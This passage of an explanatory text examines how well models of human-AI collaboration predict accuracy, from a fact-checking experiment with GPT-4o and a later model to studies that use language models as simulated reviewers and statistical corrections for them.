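The small difference from the published 73.2% comes from rounding. If the AI decides the statements in the top and bottom bands itself, its own accuracy replaces that of people there:

0.13 × 76% + 0.34 × 64% + 0.53 × 81% ≈ 74.6%.

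This is roughly the same as the last design in the table of results, for which the team predicted 74.8%. The calculation also shows why automation helps. People beat the AI in the middle band, but in the other two they sometimes overrule it when it is right.

### How good the predictions were

Predicting results to within 1.6 points is less impressive if all the designs perform about equally well. The simplest alternative, predicting the stage-one average of 73.5% for all five designs, would have been wrong by 1.9 points on average and 4.6 at worst, compared with 0.8 and 1.6 for the predictions based on V. The curve therefore improved the predictions, mostly for the design in which people got no useful information from the AI.

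The two designs with automation were also easier to predict because participants judged only some of the statements, and the researchers used the AI's known accuracy for the rest. When people decide a third of the statements, a three-point error in predicting their accuracy changes the predicted overall accuracy by only one point.

An employer choosing between two designs needs to know the difference in accuracy between them, and errors in the two predictions can add up when one is subtracted from the other. The team predicted that showing people the AI's probability would raise accuracy by 6.2 points, from 67.3% to 73.5%. The measured gain was only 3.5 points, because accuracy was higher than predicted without the probability and lower than predicted with it. The predictions ranked the two designs correctly but overstated the benefit of AI assistance by more than three quarters. If the assistance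 had cost as much as a five-point gain in accuracy was worth, an employer relying on the model would have wrongly chosen to use it.

Part of this error arose because people in the second stage were slightly less accurate even under the original design, perhaps from judging more statements and switching between designs. When the researchers estimated V again from second-stage data, the predicted gain fell from 6.2 to 5.5 points. The remaining two points of error reflect a weakness in the assumption behind the method.

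### The assumption behind the curve

The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability x they see, not on the rule for deciding what to show them. For example, people who see 70% should do equally well whether the AI gave all of those statements 70%, or gave half of them 50% and half 90%. If this assumption holds, the curve measured in stage one applies to any design.

This wasn't quite true. In stage one, people who saw 65% were judging statements that GPT-4o was unsure about. In the design without AI assistance, participants knew only that 65% of all statements were true, and many of the statements they judged were easy for GPT-4o. Those statements were probably a little easier for people too, which would explain why participants scored 68.9% instead of the predicted 67.3%.

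The error could have been much larger. If people and the AI had known exactly the same things, accuracy in this design would have been 73.5%. The measured result is about a quarter of the way from the prediction to that figure. In a profession where people and AI learn from the same textbooks and find the same cases hard, the curve could predict accuracy much less well.

The results also depend on who is using the AI. In 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and two other colleagues studied professional radiologists, using a formula that gives one weight to a person's own evidence and another to the AI's. If the two sources are independent, both weights should be 1. The fact-checkers gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's 0.8, while the radiologists gave theirs 0.87 and the AI's 0.26. A design based on the fact-checkers' curve could therefore be wrong for a hospital.

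V is also an overall accuracy, so a modeller can't use it as a detection rate. About a third of the statements were false, so the results may not carry over to work where errors are rare. Participants saw the right answer after every statement, which reviewers at work seldom do.

The sessions were also short. The median participant in stage one finished in 44 minutes, including training, and accuracy changed little during that time. The experiment therefore doesn't measure what happens over a working day, or over a year in which the AI takes all the easy cases and people get less practice. The best design beat full automation by 1.6 points and left about 45% of statements to people, so the advantage would disappear if their accuracy on those statements fell by roughly 3.5 points (1.6 / 0.45). An organization that adopted such a design could measure V again every few months on a sample of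 all its cases, including some the AI would normally decide.

People can also adapt to the design itself. Since participants gave too little weight to confident predictions, a designer might exaggerate them, for example by showing 100% whenever the AI's probability is 75% or more. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that accuracy would be 74.7% if people kept responding as they did in stage one, but would fall to 73.3% once people had learned what the exaggerated numbers meant. That is slightly worse than showing the AI's actual probabilities. The team did not test this design on people, so how quickly they would learn is unknown.

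### A new AI without new participants

GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024 but soon fell behind. Repeating the experiment for every new model would be expensive, so Agarwal and colleagues kept the human curve from stage one and changed only the AI's probabilities. For 5,000 of the statements, they replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which they ran with web search.

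| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| The AI decides when it is confident; people decide the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people in the last design | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, letting people make every decision was slightly better than full automation. With Sol, it would be more than three points worse according to the calculation, because people would overrule a much better AI. Even the best design gains less than half a point over full automation, although people decide roughly one in seven statements.

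Nobody in the experiment worked with Sol, so all the figures that involve people are untested. These figures depend on the assumption that people would respond to a 90% from Sol exactly as they did to a 90% from GPT-4o. People who knew they had a better AI might follow it more often. If they always followed it, the 83.0% would rise to 86.4%, so the predicted harm from human decisions is quite uncertain.

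The statements left to people would also be different with Sol than with GPT-4o. The participants had internet access and GPT-4o did not, which probably explains part of the participants' advantage on statements where GPT-4o's confidence was low. When Sol's confidence is low after a web search, a person who does the same search may not find anything more. People would then do worse on these statements than the curve predicts, and the small gain from including people could disappear. The conclusion that people add little to Sol on this task is therefore more certain than the estimate of how much they would harm its accuracy.

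Mistakes in the answer key matter more as the AI improves. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer, and the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that share holds generally, Sol's true error rate is closer to 5% than to 14%, though 20 statements are too few for a good estimate.

A small trial could test the recalculation by showing Sol's probabilities to new participants and comparing their accuracy with the predicted 83.0%. With 300 people judging 30 statements each, the margin of error would be about one percentage point, or somewhat more because each person's answers are correlated. That would be small enough to distinguish 83.0% from the 86.4% that people would achieve by always following Sol.

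### When people regroup

A model can predict new cases well and still be wrong about what happens when the arrangement changes. Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013), in *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?*, found this at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigned new students to squadrons of about 30 who live, eat and study together. The random assignment let the researchers measure how classmates affect each other's grades. In data from six graduating classes, the weakest third of students did better when more of their squadron had high scores on the verbal part of the SAT, the college admission test. When the share of these classmates rose by 10 percentage points, the weaker students' grade average rose by about 0.046 points as a result.

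The researchers used this estimate to design squadrons that would help the academy's weakest students. They applied the design to half of the students who entered in 2007 and 2008, and assigned the other half at random as before. The design put weak students together with many high scorers and moved many of the middling students into squadrons of their own. For the weakest third, the share of high-scoring classmates rose to 38%, compared with about 26% under random assignment. The model predicted that this would raise the weakest third's grades by 0.053 points.

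Instead, their grades fell by 0.061 points compared with the control group. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because when the researchers simulated the experiment 1,000 times assuming their model was right, the effect was negative in only 39 runs and was statistically significant in just one of those. The middling students, for whom the model had predicted almost no change, gained 0.082 points.

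The original estimate had not gone out of date either, because weak students who were randomly assigned in the same years still seemed to benefit from high-scoring classmates, by at least as much as before. The model predicted new cases well under the old arrangement but not under the new one. Surveys suggest this was because weak students in the new squadrons were much more likely to form study groups with each other, so they probably had less contact with the classmates who were supposed to help them.

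The researchers could hardly have predicted this result from their data. Some earlier squadrons had up to 50% high scorers, so a share of 38% was within the range they had already observed. They also looked for earlier squadrons that happened to have many strong and many weak students but few in between. Under four of the five definitions they tried for such squadrons, the weak students had done better than average.

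The fact-checkers worked alone and had no colleagues to turn to or avoid, but many reviewers of AI output work in teams. Suppose a company's records show that weak reviewers catch more errors when they sit with strong ones, and a simulation therefore recommends teams made up only of the strongest and the weakest. The strong reviewers might take over the difficult cases, leaving the weak ones with less practice than before. To test the recommendation, the company could record the predicted difference in detection rate, randomly assign some teams to the new arrangement, and then compare both groups using planted errors.

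## Language models as substitutes for human reviewers

Tests with real reviewers are slow and expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to play the reviewer. They describe a person in the prompt, show the model the work that person would check, and record what it approves and rejects. They can collect thousands of decisions within hours, each with a written reason.

When a language model stands in for human reviewers, its decisions are measurements of the language model. To apply them to people, the modeller has to assume that the model misses the same errors as people do, about as often and under the same conditions. The simulation can easily be mistaken for a calibrated one, because the modeller doesn't type in a detection rate and a table of 1,000 decisions looks like the result of an experiment. If the prompt also tells the model to act tired, the modeller has built in a fatigue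 effect, and any decline in the output may simply follow from the instruction.

### Turan's three labellers

Turan wanted to know how far reviewers agree on which of a coding agent's actions are risky. Language models labelled the 125 actions as safe, needing approval or to be blocked, while playing three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict follower of rules. Turan measured their agreement with **kappa**, which corrects for chance:

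kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two labellers who each call half of the actions safe at random will agree on about 50% of them. If they instead agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Turan reports a kappa of 0.52 across all three roles and concludes that reviewers agree only moderately, so there is no single correct label. But part of the disagreement comes from the roles themselves. The pragmatic labeller called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, so they had to disagree on at least 42. Even if both had ranked the actions in the same order of risk and differed only in how much risk they counted as safe, their kappa for "safe or not" would have been 0.39. (Turan's figure for this pair, with three labels instead of two, is 0.42.)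 The cautious and strict labellers, whose roles are more alike, reached 0.71. Turan could probably have raised the overall kappa by choosing three similar roles.

Turan acknowledges that the labellers are a proxy for people. Real reviewers also differ in caution, so their kappa might be close to 0.52, but checking this would require labels from real reviewers.

Language models also tend to follow a described role more closely than people who fit the description. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated respondents from the profiles of real participants in the European Social Survey and compared their answers to 15 questions about attitudes. Among people, the profile explained 19% of the variance in answers. The two models' answers varied with the profile 2.4 and 3.2 times as much as people's did. A model's repeated answers to the same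 question varied only 12% as much as the answers of real people with the same profile. If this also holds for reviewing, ten runs of a model playing a "cautious reviewer" will resemble each other far more than ten cautious people do.

### Believable is not the same as accurate

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that used language models as the actors in social simulations. In 22 of them, the main evidence for the model was a subjective judgement, such as whether its behaviour seemed believable to the researchers, paid online workers or another language model. Fifteen of those 22 had no other evidence. Almost all the studies used models without further training, so "calibration" meant rewording the prompt until the behaviour looked right. None did a sensitivity analysis, and most relied on a single run.

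A simulated reviewer could give sensible reasons for every decision and still catch twice as many errors as a person would, so believability is a particularly weak test of one. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue more generally that convincing behaviour can come from the wrong decision process, and that small changes to a role's wording or to how the program stores memories can change a simulation's conclusions. A modeller can test for sensitivity to wording by rewording the prompt, but a result that stays the same may still not match how people behave.

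### What simulated participants get right

The case for using language models in place of human reviewers rests on their low cost and on evidence that they can reproduce some human results. In the largest comparison that Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) discuss in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published studies. Models can also reproduce well-known group behaviour. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), simulated supply chain managers showed the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customer demand cause increasingly large swings in orders further up the chain, but their orders varied much less than people's.

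In the comparison with published studies, models also produced a significant effect in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. If both percentages applied to the same model, a significant simulated effect would be about as likely whether or not people had shown one, so the likelihood ratio would be about 1. The true ratio may be higher, because both figures are the highest among several models and some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. Still, if simulated reviewers do worse with a longer queue, that is weak evidence that people would.

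Simulated participants are more useful for preparing a human study. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that generates 50 simulated participants and lets researchers read their reasoning to see whether they understood the questions as intended. Using such a tool before a test with planted errors could reveal an unclear instruction or a planted "error" that is actually correct. Mistakes by the model are tolerable here because the study's results still come from people.

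### Fatigue, mistakes and differences between people

Hullman and colleagues note that some researchers favour simulated respondents for long questionnaires because they don't get tired. This lack of fatigue is a serious defect when fatigue is what the study measures. If the model sees each item in a fresh prompt, it has no record of how many it has already reviewed, so its detection rate can't depend on that number. If the prompt includes the earlier reviews, accuracy may change as the text gets longer, but only a comparison with people could show whether that change resembles fatigue.

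Models can also be bad at making human mistakes. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) tested whether they could reproduce students' wrong answers to mathematics questions. One model solved 92.4% of the questions but was right about the students' answers only 66.3% of the time. The test used models that are now old, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Newer models may be better at imitating mistakes, but they are also better at the task, so without good instructions they would probably catch more errors than people do.

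*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of language models with people who work with an AI agent. In the study, 451 people played customers asking an agent to change a flight or return a purchase, and 31 language models played the same customers. People pushed back when the agent made a mistake, while the simulated customers tended to try something else without objecting. The simulated customers also rated the agent more favourably than people did. More capable models weren't reliably more like people, except within OpenAI's GPT series.

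The choice of model mattered a lot. The simulators were scored on how closely they matched people's reactions to the agent's errors, with 100 being a perfect match. Those in the main results scored between 51 and 88, while different groups of people scored about 94 against each other. The scale measures things like emotional and accusing language, so a score of 88 doesn't mean the model notices the errors people notice. In a similar test, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found that the agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

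A simulated reviewer might therefore catch too many errors because it is more capable than people, or object to too few because it is too cooperative. These faults work in opposite directions, so a modeller can't correct for both by lowering the simulated detection rate by a standard amount. Simulations can even reverse a pattern seen in people. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who thought aloud while playing the board game Othello got fewer correct answers from their AI assistant, but simulated players who did so got more.

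Using several different models doesn't replace using several people. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found that emotion ratings had an average correlation of 0.72 between models but only 0.47 between models and people. If simulated reviewers miss too many of the same errors, an employer who uses them to decide whether to add a second reviewer would underestimate how useful a real one would be.

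Giving a model more detail about a person helps less than one might expect. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) examined "digital twins", simulated versions of 2,058 real people who had each answered more than 500 questions. In 12 experiments, they tested whether people who scored above their group's average had twins who also did. The median correlation was 0.028, close to zero. In one experiment, on how the wording of a choice affects people, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 for people), but the correlation was only 0.003. The twins used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, older model. A reviewer's twin of this quality would be almost no use for telling whether that reviewer is better than their colleagues.

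### Correcting simulated reviews with a small human sample

Even a biased simulation can be useful if people review some of the same cases. **Prediction-powered inference** uses these shared cases to correct the simulated average. A study that combines people and language models in this way is called a mixed-subjects design.

Suppose a language model reviews 1,000 items with planted errors and catches 90% of the errors. On 50 other items from the same source, people catch 70% and the model catches 88%. The corrected estimate of people's detection rate is

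human rate on shared cases + (model's rate on the 1,000 − model's rate on shared cases)

= 70% + (90% − 88%) = 72%.

The model did slightly worse on the 50 shared cases than on the 1,000, which suggests that the shared cases were slightly harder than usual. The method therefore raises the human result by two points. This works only if the 50 are a random sample of the same kind of work. If people reviewed them while fresh, the estimate applies only to fresh reviewers.

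How precise the estimate is depends on the correlation, r, between human and model results on the same cases. If each review is independent, the squared standard error is

(0.21 + 0.106 − 2r × √(0.21 × 0.106)) / 50 + 0.09 / 1,000.

Here 0.21 is the variance of the human results (0.7 × 0.3), 0.106 is the variance of the model's results on the shared cases, and 0.09 is the variance of its results on the 1,000 cases. The human results alone have a standard error of √(0.21 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.5, the correction reduces the standard error to about 5.9 points. With no correlation, the correction increases it to about 8 points, because the model's results on the 50 shared cases add random variation and no information about people. For these detection rates, the correction helps only if the correlation r is above about 0.37.

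A tuned version avoids most of this risk by multiplying the correction of two percentage points by a weight that depends on the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the weight is about 0.67 and the estimate becomes 71.3%. At a correlation of zero, the weight is zero, so the estimate stays at 70%. The table assumes the modeller knows the correlation.

| Correlation | Standard error, plain correction | Standard error, tuned correction | Human reviews needed for the same precision as the tuned version |
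|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 points | 6.5 points | 50 |
| 0.2 | 7.2 points | 6.4 points | 52 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 points | 5.7 points | 66 |

Even with a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 simulated reviews add only as much information as about 16 more human reviews. Simulating a million more would add the equivalent of about one further human review, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small human sample.

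A correlation of 0.5 is also close to the highest possible with these detection rates. The maximum is 0.56, which would occur if the model caught all 35 of the errors that people caught and nine others. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a model's scores for 100 conference papers correlated at 0.53 with human reviewers' scores. But the test left out papers with borderline scores, which probably made agreement higher than it would be in ordinary reviewing.

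The modeller has to estimate the correlation from the same 50 cases, which adds error. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for data following a bell curve, the tuned version beats human data alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of shared cases. For 50 cases, the threshold is 0.14. Catches and misses don't follow a bell curve, so this is only a rough guide.

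Gains in real studies have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. This improved precision by the same amount as 1,275 more human decisions would have. A gain this small may still be worthwhile if simulated responses are nearly free.

*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) recommends a simpler method for randomised experiments, such as a comparison of two review schedules. The researcher includes the model's prediction for each participant as an extra variable in an ordinary regression. If the predictions are uninformative, the regression gives them almost no weight, and the result is close to the plain difference between the groups.

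### Which parameters still need people

Models are more useful for predicting differences between items than between people. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (2024) reached this conclusion in a study of how people use language. This distinction also helps explain why reports on digital twins disagree. According to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), an earlier study found a much higher correlation because it compared each person with their twin across many questions, rather than comparing many people with their twins on the same question. A twin can do well on the first comparison just by reproducing how most people answer each question.

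In a study of reviewers, a model may therefore help to show which planted errors are hard, and this can improve an estimate of fatigue even if the model never tires. Suppose people catch 80% of errors early in the queue and 62% of errors 100 items later, an apparent loss of 18 points. The model, which sees every item in a fresh prompt, catches 92% of the early errors and 86% of the late ones. Fatigue can't explain its six-point drop, so the late errors were probably harder. With a weight of 0.67, the corrected loss is

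18 − 0.67 × 6 ≈ 14 points.

This would lower the estimate from above the break-even value of 14.5 to just below it, though a real study would need far more than 50 errors to distinguish 14 from 18. All the information about fatigue still comes from people.

| Parameter | What a language model can add | What people must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of each planted error | A first ranking | Results on a sample of the errors, to check the ranking |
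| Detection rate and false-alarm rate when fresh | Some precision, if its results correlate with people's | The rates themselves |
| Loss per 100 items | A correction for harder errors late in the queue | Reviews from early and late in the queue |
| Differences between reviewers | Very little | Repeated tests of each reviewer |
| Retention rate | Very little, because a fixed model doesn't lose skill without practice | Tests months apart, with records of practice |

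Modellers also need data from real people to learn how these parameters are related, such as whether experienced reviewers tire more slowly. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) used simulated survey respondents to fit equations that predicted performance from attitudes and engagement, then applied the equations to real people. On average, the predictions were worse than assuming everyone had the average score. A modeller who took the link between experience and fatigue from simulated reviewers could therefore predict fatigue less accurately than one who ignored experience.
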